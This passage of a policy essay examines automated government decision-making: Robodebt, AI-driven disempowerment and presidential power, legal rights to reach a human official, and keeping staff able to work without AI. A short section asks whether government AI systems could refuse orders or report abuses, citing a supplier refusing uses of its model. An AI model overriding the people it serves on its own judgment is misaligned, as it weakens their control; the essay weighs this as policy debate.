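| 2018 | An official at Social Services asked for outside legal advice. | Her superiors declined. Another manager later obtained a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. |

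The 95% figure doesn't separate small differences from large ones, but it should have stopped anyone from using averages without further evidence. The commission found that officials had misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman. It was struck by how far they would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

Robodebt is good evidence that removing a human check can do great harm, though it gives little reason to expect officials to stop an unlawful scheme. Many officials saw the problem but achieved little while the scheme lasted, and others kept it running. If software had done all the work, fewer people could have noticed the false debts.

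The objectors and their records mattered more afterwards. The commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 10,000 exhibits, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It used emails and drafts to work out who had known what.

### The scale of the harm

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. SBS reports that people have linked the scheme to several suicides.

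Press reports value the 2020 settlement with victims at A$1.2 billion or A$1.8 billion, depending on which debts they count. Either way, most of it was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The victims' lawyers had reopened the case using evidence the royal commission uncovered about what officials knew.

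An official investigation found in 2024 that two former heads of Human Services had breached the public service's code of conduct. It upheld 12 breaches against Kathryn Campbell, including a failure to seek legal advice, and 13 against her successor, Renée Leon, according to The New Daily (2024). Ten other officials had breached the code, but the investigators did not name them.

The 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) include consulting frontline staff about new programmes, giving them better ways to report problems, and having senior managers spend time in frontline jobs. A department can do these things only if it still has frontline staff. The commission also warned that any reform would depend on the government of the day, because ministers set the culture in which officials decide whether to speak up.

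### Whether AI destroys institutions

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that AI weakens expertise because employees lose skills and no longer pass knowledge on to one another. They also argue that it hides moral choices inside software, where nobody can debate them or make an exception, and that it isolates people, who get used to a flattering machine and become worse at handling disagreement with colleagues. They think this would happen even if AI respected privacy and equality.

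Evidence supports parts of the argument, including the case of the accounting firm whose staff forgot how their own reports worked. Robodebt fits the claim about hidden choices, since averaging incomes was a policy choice that few people outside the departments could see. There is much less evidence that AI makes officials unable to cooperate. The conclusion that public institutions will die is a very strong claim about the future.

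Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare real AI systems with ideal institutions, according to Paul Horwitz's review in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Similarly, AI at Canada's tax agency can be compared with the agency's staff, who usually failed to give auditors accurate answers about individual taxes. Horwitz adds that public trust in institutions and their own staff's commitment to them were falling well before AI arrived.

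Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions were already fragile. They also discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who would allow AI in public bodies if named people stayed accountable and staff could verify its work. Hartzog and Silbey object that managers under pressure to save money would weaken these conditions. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to the safeguards around human officials. An ombudsman, a tribunal and two legal departments, all staffed by people, failed to stop Robodebt.

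### If states no longer need people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that governments have served their people partly because they needed them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers fight and officials keep the state running, so a government that treats them badly enough may lose revenue or face a strike or a mutiny. If AI did most of this work, a government could tax the owners of AI systems and run its offices and army with few people. It would then have less to lose by ignoring everyone else. This could happen without anyone planning it, since each replacement of people with AI could look like an ordinary saving.

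The paper compares such a government to one that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on taxpayers. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive. Norway has remained a democracy with generous public services despite its oil wealth, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Pensioners also complicate the argument. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote.

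A supporter could answer that votes count only if a losing leader has to leave office, and that this depends on soldiers, police and officials refusing to help the leader stay. O'Keefe and colleagues call AI a centralising technology because a government can control data centres and models more easily than the skills of millions of people.

No government is close to running without people. Even after steep cuts, the US tax agency had tens of thousands of employees. The paper therefore describes a possible future, and the current use of AI in public offices is only weak evidence for it.

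### A leader who needs fewer people to cooperate

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the US Justice Department, describes five ways in which AI could strengthen a president. Four would extend what the president can do: AI-driven emergencies, automated law enforcement, mass propaganda, and military systems too secret and too fast for Congress to oversee. The fifth would tighten the president's control over officials. A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every government memo against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never considered.

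Automated enforcement could also make old laws harsher without any vote. If the fine for an offence is $500 and officials catch one offender in 20, the average penalty per offence is $25. Software that catches every offender would raise that average to $500. Legislators may have set the fine that high because they expected most offenders to escape. They could lower the fine, though, and catching everyone may be fairer than having police mostly stop people from one neighbourhood.

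Part of what Rozenshtein describes has already happened. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign. The model that checks every memo is still a forecast. Rozenshtein says existing technology could do it, but in May 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that AI had not yet transformed how the executive branch works.

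Elections and courts would remain, and both helped to end or expose Robodebt. The government abandoned averaging in November 2019, when a court case had made it impossible to defend. Labor promised a royal commission before the 2022 election, won, and set one up. But the scheme continued for two years and eight months after the tribunal's March 2017 ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI systems could act so quickly that judges would have no time to stop them and could only order compensation afterwards.

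Rozenshtein thinks AI could help government provide faster and less biased services, but he argues that slow procedures and independent-minded officials, though a nuisance, also protect against tyranny. He and his co-authors accept that reasonable people disagree about how much of this friction is worth keeping. The case for keeping it is strongest where a mistake or an abuse would be hard to reverse, as with arrests or the use of force, and weakest for routine services such as renewing a licence.

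### Whether AI systems could object

O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, governments will build AI systems to obey their superiors and keep secrets. They also ask whether designers could instead make systems that report abuses to Congress or automatically comply with court orders. Unlike an official, such a system would have no career to protect. Rozenshtein supports research on AI that follows the law, but says nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what that means.

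In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its model, and the Pentagon replaced the model. A government that dismisses thousands of officials for refusing an order has to find thousands of replacements. It can replace an AI supplier everywhere with a single decision, although carrying it out can take months. There is also a democratic objection to letting suppliers choose which orders a government may carry out, since no one elected them.

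Software is well suited to the more modest task of keeping records. Officials from the two Australian departments discussed Robodebt in October 2014 at informal meetings without minutes. A drafting system that stored every version of a document could immediately show who had deleted the word "averaging" from a minister's briefing, if the law required the department to keep the versions and give them to investigators.

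A simple rule in Robodebt's software could have blocked the unlawful debts by requiring an official to record other evidence before the system issued a debt based on averaged income. The department would have had to add this rule, and its senior officials had already received advice that should have led them to do so.

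## Legal rights to reach a person and to have a person decide

Lawmakers who promise people "a human" may mean any of four rights: to use a service offline, to speak to an official, to have a person make a decision, or to have a person reconsider it. The difference would matter to Nadia, a hypothetical claimant. Her former employer reports her last wages late, so a program classifies her as working again and stops her income support on 1 July. She has a letter proving that she lost the job in May. She owns a mobile phone but no computer, and her rent is due on 10 July.

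| Right | Who needs it, and when | What the official must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| To use a service offline | Anyone who can't or won't go online, at any stage | Accept forms and documents and put them on the file |
| To speak to an official | Anyone with a question or problem, at any stage | Open the file, explain it, and fix the problem or reach someone who can |
| To have a person decide | Anyone facing a serious decision, before it takes effect | Read the evidence and reach a different result from the software |
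| To have a person reconsider | Anyone harmed by a decision, afterwards | Take new evidence, overturn the decision and restart the payment |

An agency can grant one of these rights without the others. A clerk at a counter may take Nadia's letter but have no power over her payment, and an official may decide her case without speaking to her. The table describes what would make each right useful, and most existing laws require less.

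### The Brussels counter, telephone and post

Brussels has one of the clearest rights to use public services offline. An ordinance of early 2024 requires the region's public authorities to put their procedures online. Under Article 13, they must also help people use the online version and offer an alternative to it. At a minimum, they must provide a physical reception, a telephone service and contact by post. Any user can rely on this, although an authority may exclude procedures that people carry out for their work.

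The dispute was about two exceptions. One lets an authority replace the counter, telephone and post with other measures that give an equivalent service. The other excuses an authority from requirements that would be a disproportionate burden, if it has assessed the burden and documented the result. Fourteen associations and two trade unions asked the courts to strike out both. They argued that nothing could really replace the three channels, and that the second exception let authorities go entirely digital. Unia, Belgium's equality body, supported them with figures showing that half of people aged 55 to 74 had difficulty with digital services. The Brussels government replied that small authorities needed flexibility, and suggested mobile visits, local advice sessions and partnerships with other authorities.

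The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Arrêt n° 126/2025* of 25 September 2025 rejected the associations' challenge, but only on a strict reading of the exceptions. A replacement must be non-digital and give a service at least equivalent to each of the three channels, and an authority can't use the burden exception to drop them. This reading gave the associations most of the protection they wanted. The court also said that the constitution doesn't prescribe any particular channel, but that it would be disproportionate to leave vulnerable people without effective access because no offline route exists.

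The right gives weaker guarantees about the service itself. An early draft provided for "interactions" with an official, but the final Article 13 doesn't mention an official. A reception desk is presumably staffed by a person, but the text doesn't specify whether a person must answer the telephone, so an authority might argue that an AI voice agent is enough. Legal advisers at Belgium's Council of State had also asked for minimum standards on cost, quality, opening hours and distance, but the legislators required only "adequate" access and suitable hours.

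The minister also gave no answer when asked about new funds for counters, according to *Bruxelles numérique compte rendu de la commission interparlementaire du 6 décembre*, an account by Lire et Ecrire, the literacy charity that led the court case. The campaign has since called for a constitutional right not to use the internet, according to a later presentation by the charity.

### Article 22 and decisions made only by machine

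The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with the third and fourth rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a subsistence payment clearly has such an effect. The article applies to decisions made by fixed rules as well as by AI, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt.

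Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision. In the first two cases, the person is entitled at least to have a human intervene, to put their side and to contest the decision. Public bodies will usually rely on the third, for which Article 22 requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. According to the regulation's introductory notes, these measures should include human intervention in every case, but the notes are only guidance for judges. A benefits claimant may therefore have a weaker guarantee of human intervention than a bank customer.

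In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her credit score but would not disclose what went into it, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU, the EU's top court, held that the score could itself be the decision because lenders drew heavily on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that this ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the judges treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

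The ruling makes it harder for an agency to escape Article 22 by placing an official between the score and the claimant. If caseworkers stop payments in almost every case a fraud score flags, the score may count as the decision. But a court has to look at what happens in the particular office. Polish job counsellors, for example, almost never changed a profile but had supplied most of the answers behind it, so a court could have ruled either way.

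### Duties to supervise the software

The EU's AI Act instead places duties on those who build and use high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or stop essential benefits. Designers must make it possible for a person to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The authority using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and power to act. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

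A claimant can't use these duties to reach the person who supervises the system. But the Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role in them, which could help them prepare an appeal.

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI used to decide whether people still qualify for benefits is high-impact. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also give people harmed by a decision "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using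 the AI.

The rules on high-impact AI have broad exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, though the agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary. Small, short pilots are largely exempt. The rules also do not set out a way for claimants to enforce them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says that leaving so much to each agency makes consistent practice harder.

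OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and the AI Act has a similar exclusion, so neither would have covered Robodebt. A telephone chatbot might fall outside the strictest rules in OMB's memorandum because it answers questions without deciding anything, even though a caller who never gets past it could lose a benefit.

### Laws that require a transfer to a person

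In the United States, the laws and bills that would let callers leave an automated line mostly apply to businesses. The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would make a company disclose at the start of a call that it is using AI and, if the caller asked, transfer them immediately to a person in the United States. But the bill defines a business as an organisation set up to make a profit, and a consumer as somebody buying goods or services, so it wouldn't help a person ringing a benefits agency. For the government's own call centres, it provides for a report that would include jobs lost to AI. Its two sponsors introduced it in July 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the current term ends in January 2027.

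California's governor signed AB 1609 into law on 28 September 2026. From January 2027, a business with annual revenue above $500 million must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day. The text, published on GovBuddy as *AB 1609* (2026), also limits waits after the first connection to 15 minutes at a time and an hour in total. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, and does not cover public agencies.

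The bill's history shows how such a right can be narrowed. In January the legislator who wrote it promised customers a "real human who can understand their situation and help solve the problem" within five minutes, according to *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (2026). In a June letter, opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would do, or only one able to resolve the issue (CalChamber, 2026). The final law defines an agent as a person who provides customer service or support, and doesn't require that person to have any power to fix the problem.

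Only public prosecutors can directly enforce California's chatbot law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers may still be able to sue under the state's general law on unfair competition, according to the National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. On 20 October, New York City proposed a rule that would require businesses to let customers reach a person with a single button or command, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*.

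Representative Haley Stevens has proposed more staff for the US Social Security Administration rather than a right to be transferred to a person. Her bill would restore the agency's workforce to its level before the 2025 cuts and put most of the new employees in customer service, according to WVPE's *Stevens seeks to restore Social Security Administration staffing* (2026). Callers need both measures, because a right to a transfer only moves them from a chatbot to a queue if the agency is short of staff. Without that right, the agency could still assign its new employees to jobs where callers can't reach them.

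### Nadia's ten days

The table assumes that Nadia lives under each law in turn and that its high-risk or high-impact rules are in force.

| Law | Before her payment stops | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels ordinance | No right to a human decision | She can take her letter to a counter |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A program can stop the payment alone only if a law authorises it | Human intervention, if the authorising law provides it |
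| EU AI Act | If the program counts as AI, a trained person must be able to override it | An explanation of the AI's part in the decision |
| OMB memorandum | If it counts as AI, the agency must have tested it and arranged oversight | Timely human review and appeal, when appropriate |
| California's AB 1609 | Nothing | Nothing from the agency, though her phone company may owe her a call with a person |

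None of these provisions sets a deadline for an official to read Nadia's letter or keeps her payments going while she waits. Other laws may do so. In the United States, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments. Nadia needs this kind of protection most, because even an accurate and fair review that finds in her favour in September would come two months after her rent was due.

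### Whether people need a human decision at all

The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against a general right to have a person decide. Huq finds that none of four possible grounds justifies one: that people are more accurate, that they let the individual take part and give reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the case, and that automation harms others. Officials also make mistakes, and many decide on paper without hearing from anyone. Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

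A score is well calibrated if the predicted outcome happens about as often as the score implies. If a program gives 100 claimants an 80% chance of having an undeclared job, about 80 of them should have one. If that holds for claimants in general but only 40 of every 100 homeless claimants with the same score have an undeclared job, the program is badly calibrated for homeless people, and a court could order the agency to correct it.

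Individual appeals can add errors, according to the Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* Its hypothetical example is wealthy parents who win higher grades for children who rightly received low ones. The same can happen in a benefits office. Suppose an agency refuses 200 claims, 20 of them wrongly. Of those 20 people, 5 appeal and 4 win. Another 40 people whose claims were rightly refused appeal, and 10 win because they argue well. There are now 16 wrong refusals and 10 wrong approvals, so the number of wrong decisions has risen from 20 to 26.

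Robodebt partly supports Huq's argument. The fault was in the method, so a test of the whole scheme could expose it, whereas one claimant's victory at a tribunal changed nothing for anyone else. But the department's own analysis had already indicated the fault, and officials continued the scheme anyway. Enforcing a right to a well-calibrated decision would have required someone outside the department who could see the figures and go to court.

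The proposal does less for Nadia. A perfectly calibrated 80% score is still wrong about 20 of every 100 people who receive it, and she may be one of them. She has a letter that the program hasn't received. Huq's supporters could answer that she needs a way to submit it, but not necessarily to a person. If software read the letter and restored her payment in five minutes, she would be better off than with an official who took three weeks. That answer works for simple mistakes, but not if the software wrongly rejects the letter as a forgery, because she then needs somebody who can look at the case independently of the software.

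The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that Huq accepts that people may make some decisions better than machines. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think this is true of decisions about people in general, because these involve emotional and moral considerations. They argue that automation relies too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the decision itself. They also accept that people often review algorithms badly, so they can't offer human review as an easy solution.

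*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) suggests a middle course of judging a rule by how closely it considers the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm a mistake would do. An agency could then let software choose the date of Nadia's next appointment on fairly weak evidence, but would need much stronger evidence before letting it stop the money for her rent.

Suppose instead that Nadia really did break a rule, by missing a renewal deadline while she was in hospital. The data are correct and the program is perfectly calibrated, so Huq's right would not help her. In *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, Sofia Ranchordás (2022) argues that officials should be able to forgive good-faith mistakes under limited conditions and give vulnerable people a second chance to use their rights. She wants administrative law to protect empathy, which she defines as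 the ability to relate to others and understand a situation from several perspectives.

Cary Coglianese raises a similar worry in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, but is more optimistic about automation. Coglianese thinks responsible automation can satisfy existing administrative law but could still lack human empathy. Coglianese also acknowledges that human offices can be cold. Indiana's call centre was staffed by people when it cut off benefits to a woman with cancer for missing an interview.

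The main danger of empathy is favouritism. An official may forgive a claimant who is polite, fluent or familiar and refuse another with the same excuse. Ranchordás says she doesn't want a long list of exceptions or fully individual justice, which limits the danger but makes it harder to say who should be forgiven. Part of the solution could be an ordinary rule under which software gives everyone 30 days' grace after a first missed deadline and leaves only the unusual cases to an official.

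Huq and Ranchordás disagree less than they seem to. Huq is mostly concerned with bad methods, which call for testing the whole system, while Ranchordás is mostly concerned with correct but harsh results, which call for someone with the power to make an exception. Neither remedy requires a person to make every decision from the start. Green argues that an official can meet such a requirement by approving every result the system produces, without protecting anybody.

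### Cost, delay and the official who can only read the screen

Human contact is expensive. CalChamber complained of "significant operational and compliance costs" when it opposed California's bill in May, and a public agency would have costs too. If 100,000 callers a month asked for a person and each call took 12 minutes, the agency would need staff for 20,000 hours of calls, or about 167 employees if each spent 120 hours a month on the telephone. If the law gave the right only to people whose payment the agency had refused, reduced or stopped, and they made 10,000 calls of 30 minutes each, the agency would need about 42 employees. Small authorities could also share a counter, as the Brussels government suggested.

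A narrower right may exclude people who don't know that they are about to lose a payment. Someone who rings about a confusing letter may need to speak to a person more than someone whose payment has already stopped. The law could therefore include anyone who has received a warning letter, though this would lead to more calls.

Deadlines for reaching a person can cause delays elsewhere. *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the free-market Reason Foundation, called the original five-minute limit too rigid. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a fixed clock would push agents to end calls sooner to reach the next caller. An agency could meet a 15-minute target by hurrying Nadia off the telephone, and she would have to ring again. A second deadline for somebody with power over the case to deal with the problem would help.

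Requiring a person to make every decision would delay straightforward claims, which would wait behind difficult ones. A law could let software grant claims in full but require an official to refuse, reduce or stop a payment. If 800 of an office's 1,000 weekly claims were clear approvals, officials would have five times as long for each of the other 200. The state would have to accept some mistaken payments, which it could find by checking a sample. Officials would also need the original documents and enough time to read them.

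The hardest objection is that the person may be unable to help. Callers to the US Social Security Administration have reached employees who couldn't help with their case, and California's law would allow the same. Legislators could answer this by specifying the powers the official must have. In Nadia's case, the official would need to be able to open her file, see why the program stopped her payment, accept her letter, and either correct the decision or pass it to a named colleague who must correct it by a set date.

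Giving every call handler the power to restart payments would make mistakes and fraud more likely, and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned about the security risks of handling accounts by telephone. A more limited power would provide much of the benefit. After checking Nadia's identity, the call handler could restore her payment for two weeks while a caseworker examined the letter. If the letter was genuine, she would have been able to pay her rent, and if it was false, the state would have lost at most two weeks' money, which it could try to recover.

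## Keeping the ability to work without the AI

If the software fails while Nadia's claim is open, her right to reach an official helps only if that official can still decide the claim. A public body can prepare for this by writing a fallback plan, employing enough people, giving them practice, buying from several suppliers, running its own model, or reserving some work for people. Each measure guards against different failures, so an agency with only one may be much less prepared than it believes.

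*Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, an essay by five master's students at the London School of Economics, says that central banks, regulators and government bodies have put a great deal of effort into training staff to use AI safely. These bodies also have frameworks listing the skills staff should have, but few appear to check whether those skills are fading. This is an informed impression, not a survey finding, because the students relied on published research and tried out some ideas with a small group at the Bank of England.

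They suggest that teams assess their skills together, because people can stay confident in a skill after losing it. They also suggest keeping an up-to-date list of the tasks each team has handed to AI and the skills those tasks used to exercise. The list would take little effort to keep, and managers could use it to see which skills may have faded, though they would still have to test whether anyone could do the work without AI.

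### Written plans and rehearsals

Canada requires departments to plan for the loss of high-impact automated systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, applied to any technology that makes or supports a decision about a client, including programs that follow fixed rules, so it would have covered a scheme like Robodebt. Departments rate each system from level I, for little or no impact on people, to level IV, for very high impact. At levels III and IV, they must have recovery strategies and continuity plans in case the system becomes unavailable. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, explain that these cases include a decision to suspend the system, as well as technical faults and cyber-attacks. Including suspensions is useful because they could easily last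 longer than faults.

The directive doesn't specify how much work a department must be able to do without the system, or for how long, and it leaves the details of continuity planning to separate security rules. It requires training in how the system works, so that employees can review and explain its output, but it doesn't require anyone to practise deciding cases without it. Enforcement also seems to have been light at first. In their review, Bitar and colleagues counted only five impact assessments published since April 2019, and the Secretariat had not yet disciplined anyone. They attribute the low number of assessments partly to the pandemic and to an exemption for older systems.

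Hospitals provide better evidence about fallback plans, because cyber-attacks have often cut them off from their computers, though the systems they lost were mostly ordinary record-keeping software. The university hospital in Ulm, Germany, spent eight months finding out which of its work depended on computers and preparing paper alternatives. At the start, only one of the 60 units examined had a plan for an IT failure, and by the end almost nine in ten had one (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023, *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken*). Under these plans, an intensive care unit would print its medication orders every day, staff would carry paper requests around the building on a fixed route, and nursing students would help with the writing.

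In May 2022 the hospital spent three hours rehearsing the first 72 hours of a complete failure. The organisers concluded that departments would manage only a quarter to a third of their normal work. The blood bank, which still worked mostly on paper, coped best. Participants rated the exercise's usefulness at 85 out of 100 but the hospital's readiness at 34. Pfenninger and colleagues think the eight months of preparation did more good than the drill, which suggests that an agency with little money should begin with the plan.

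A drill for IT outages takes fairly little staff time. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea ran in July 2024 on a virtual copy of its building. Sixty staff took seven simulated patients from registration to payment. By the hospital's figures, this used about 79 hours of staff time, compared with 150 for the previous year's conventional drill, not counting the cost of building the platform. All seven patients completed the process, but the hospital typically sees 3,500 outpatients a day, so the drill tested whether the procedure worked, not how many people it could serve. The network and internal messaging also kept running in the scenario.

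Actually switching the system off is a stronger test. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main system for about 90 minutes, starting at 2 a.m., to upgrade it. Staff used a small emergency system to issue 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. A benefits agency could similarly turn off its AI in one office for a day during a quiet week and count the claims its officials decide.

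A plan for working without the AI can easily overlook the catch-up work afterwards and the need to notice the problem in the first place. After a ransomware attack in 2020, staff at a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network had to send stored images to the archive by hand and dictate reports again once the network returned, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. A benefits office would likewise have to enter its handwritten decisions later, which would slow its recovery. Somebody also has to notice the problem before the plan can start. Bae and colleagues cite a German exercise in which attackers tampered with the readings on patient monitors, and only about 60% of the 20 or so nurses noticed. An office should therefore rehearse a day when the AI is running but giving bad answers, as well as a day when it is off.

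### Enough officials, and officials in practice

An agency needs enough officials to carry out its fallback plan. It could set a minimum staffing level based on how many cases its staff can clear without AI, though no government seems to do this yet. A headcount alone would be a weaker rule, because a recruit who had never decided a claim without AI would count the same as an experienced official.

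A hypothetical office receives 1,000 cases a day and has 60 officials, who can each clear 20 cases a day with AI or 10 without it. To handle 80% of the cases without AI, it would need 80 officials. If each post cost £50,000 a year, the extra 20 would cost £1 million a year.

Regular unaided work costs much less. If every official spent 10% of their time working without AI, the office would clear 1,140 cases a day, which is 5% below its maximum of 1,200 but still more than arrive. The practice would protect the officials' skill, but 60 skilled people can clear only 600 cases a day without AI, so unaided capacity would stay at 60%. The table shows the results if officials who never practise keep 80% of their skill and those who practise keep all of it.

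| Officials | Time spent working unaided | Cases a day with AI available | Cases a day if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 1,200 | 480 |
| 60 | 10% | 1,140 | 600 |
| 80 | None | 1,600 | 640 |
| 80 | 10% | 1,520 | 800 |

Officials need practice to stay able to do the job, and the number of officials limits how many cases an office can get through. An office that hires 20 more people but never lets them work unaided reaches only 64%. These figures depend on 10% being enough practice, which nobody seems to have tested on caseworkers.

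The office could make good use of the extra 20 officials. With 80 people, everyone could spend three-quarters of their time working without AI and the office would still clear all 1,000 cases. Alternatively, the extra 20 could visit claimants who struggle with forms. A finance ministry would still be right that 80 people were doing work that 50 could do.

The office could instead train 20 officials from other departments and bring each of them in for ten days' practice a year, a total of 200 working days, or slightly less than one full-time post. Failed exams among the IRS's transferred staff suggest that the training would have to come before the emergency. A shared reserve is less useful if all the departments use the same model, because they will all want their people back on the day it fails.

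Airlines have dealt with a similar problem since autopilots became routine. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in pilots' training and to let them fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when they had little else to do. The alert was advisory, so airlines could decide how much practice was enough.

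In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If caseworkers are similar, they should practise making the whole decision from the original documents, because writing the refusal letter without the AI would mostly exercise a skill they are less likely to lose.

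Officials could also practise on closed claims whose correct outcome the agency already knows. Mistakes would not harm any claimant, and managers could score the results. But closed claims add nothing to the day's output, so spending the same 10% of time on them would reduce it to 1,080 cases instead of 1,140.

### Recruits who decide before the AI does

Practice preserves skills that officials already have. For newcomers, the LSE students suggest that staff should work on a problem before seeing the AI's output, and that junior staff should learn the basics by doing the work directly. A recruit in a benefits office might read a claim, write down a provisional decision and the reasons, and only then open the AI's recommendation. A supervisor would discuss any differences with them. The recruit would learn to decide claims and be less likely to accept a wrong answer just because it was already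 on the screen. The AI would catch some beginners' mistakes, which would give claimants some protection.

If the office hires six people a year and each spends the first six months working this way, at 10 cases a day instead of 20, the office would lose about 30 cases a day on average, or 2.5% of its maximum output. That is a small loss if it prevents the decline described earlier, in which unaided capacity fell to 30% as veterans left.

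The evidence for this approach is indirect. The programmers who learned without an AI assistant understood their new tools better than those who had one. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey of surgical trainees at a trauma centre after a cyber-attack. Trainees who were good with digital systems found it hard to adapt to manual ones. Senior surgeons had to teach them during the crisis, and the hospital was fortunate to have some who could. Nobody seems to have tried this approach with caseworkers and measured what they could do a year later.

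Vincent quotes an American defence official who requires staff to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wants to force them to learn to use AI, which is reasonable because using it well is a skill too. The rule would do less damage to their other skills if staff had to write their own draft first.

### Several suppliers

After its difficulties in removing Claude, the Pentagon decided to buy from more companies. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in May 2026 that it would never again be "single-threaded" on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release under the Pentagon's new name, lists eight companies whose products the department will use on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection,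 Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in models from several vendors. It also tells them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It orders a training curriculum in how to use AI, but the published text does not require the ability to work without it.

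Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon less than it may seem, because they don't all sell the same thing. Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a commentary, predicts that SpaceX will provide connectivity, OpenAI and Google will provide models, and Nvidia will provide chips. Defense One quotes an Oracle executive who expects different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code, analysing data or choosing targets. If so, the Pentagon could end up with four models that are each hard to replace for the job they do best. To be able to replace one, it would need to keep a second model tested and ready for each important task.

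OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires civilian agencies to include protections against vendor lock-in in their contracts, where applicable. Examples include knowledge transfer to the agency, portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, and clear prices. When a contract ends, the agency and the supplier should agree on what will be transferred and in what format. The rules don't cover ordinary commercial products that happen to contain AI, such as a word processor.

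Cheap deals can leave out what an agency needs to switch to another company's model. According to *The coming AI reckoning* (Garland, 2026), the $1 and 47-cent offers to federal agencies generally covered only the companies' own chat screens, not the programming interfaces that let an agency build one tool and run it on any company's model. The State Department had built StateChat to run on more than one model, and the department could switch models within days.

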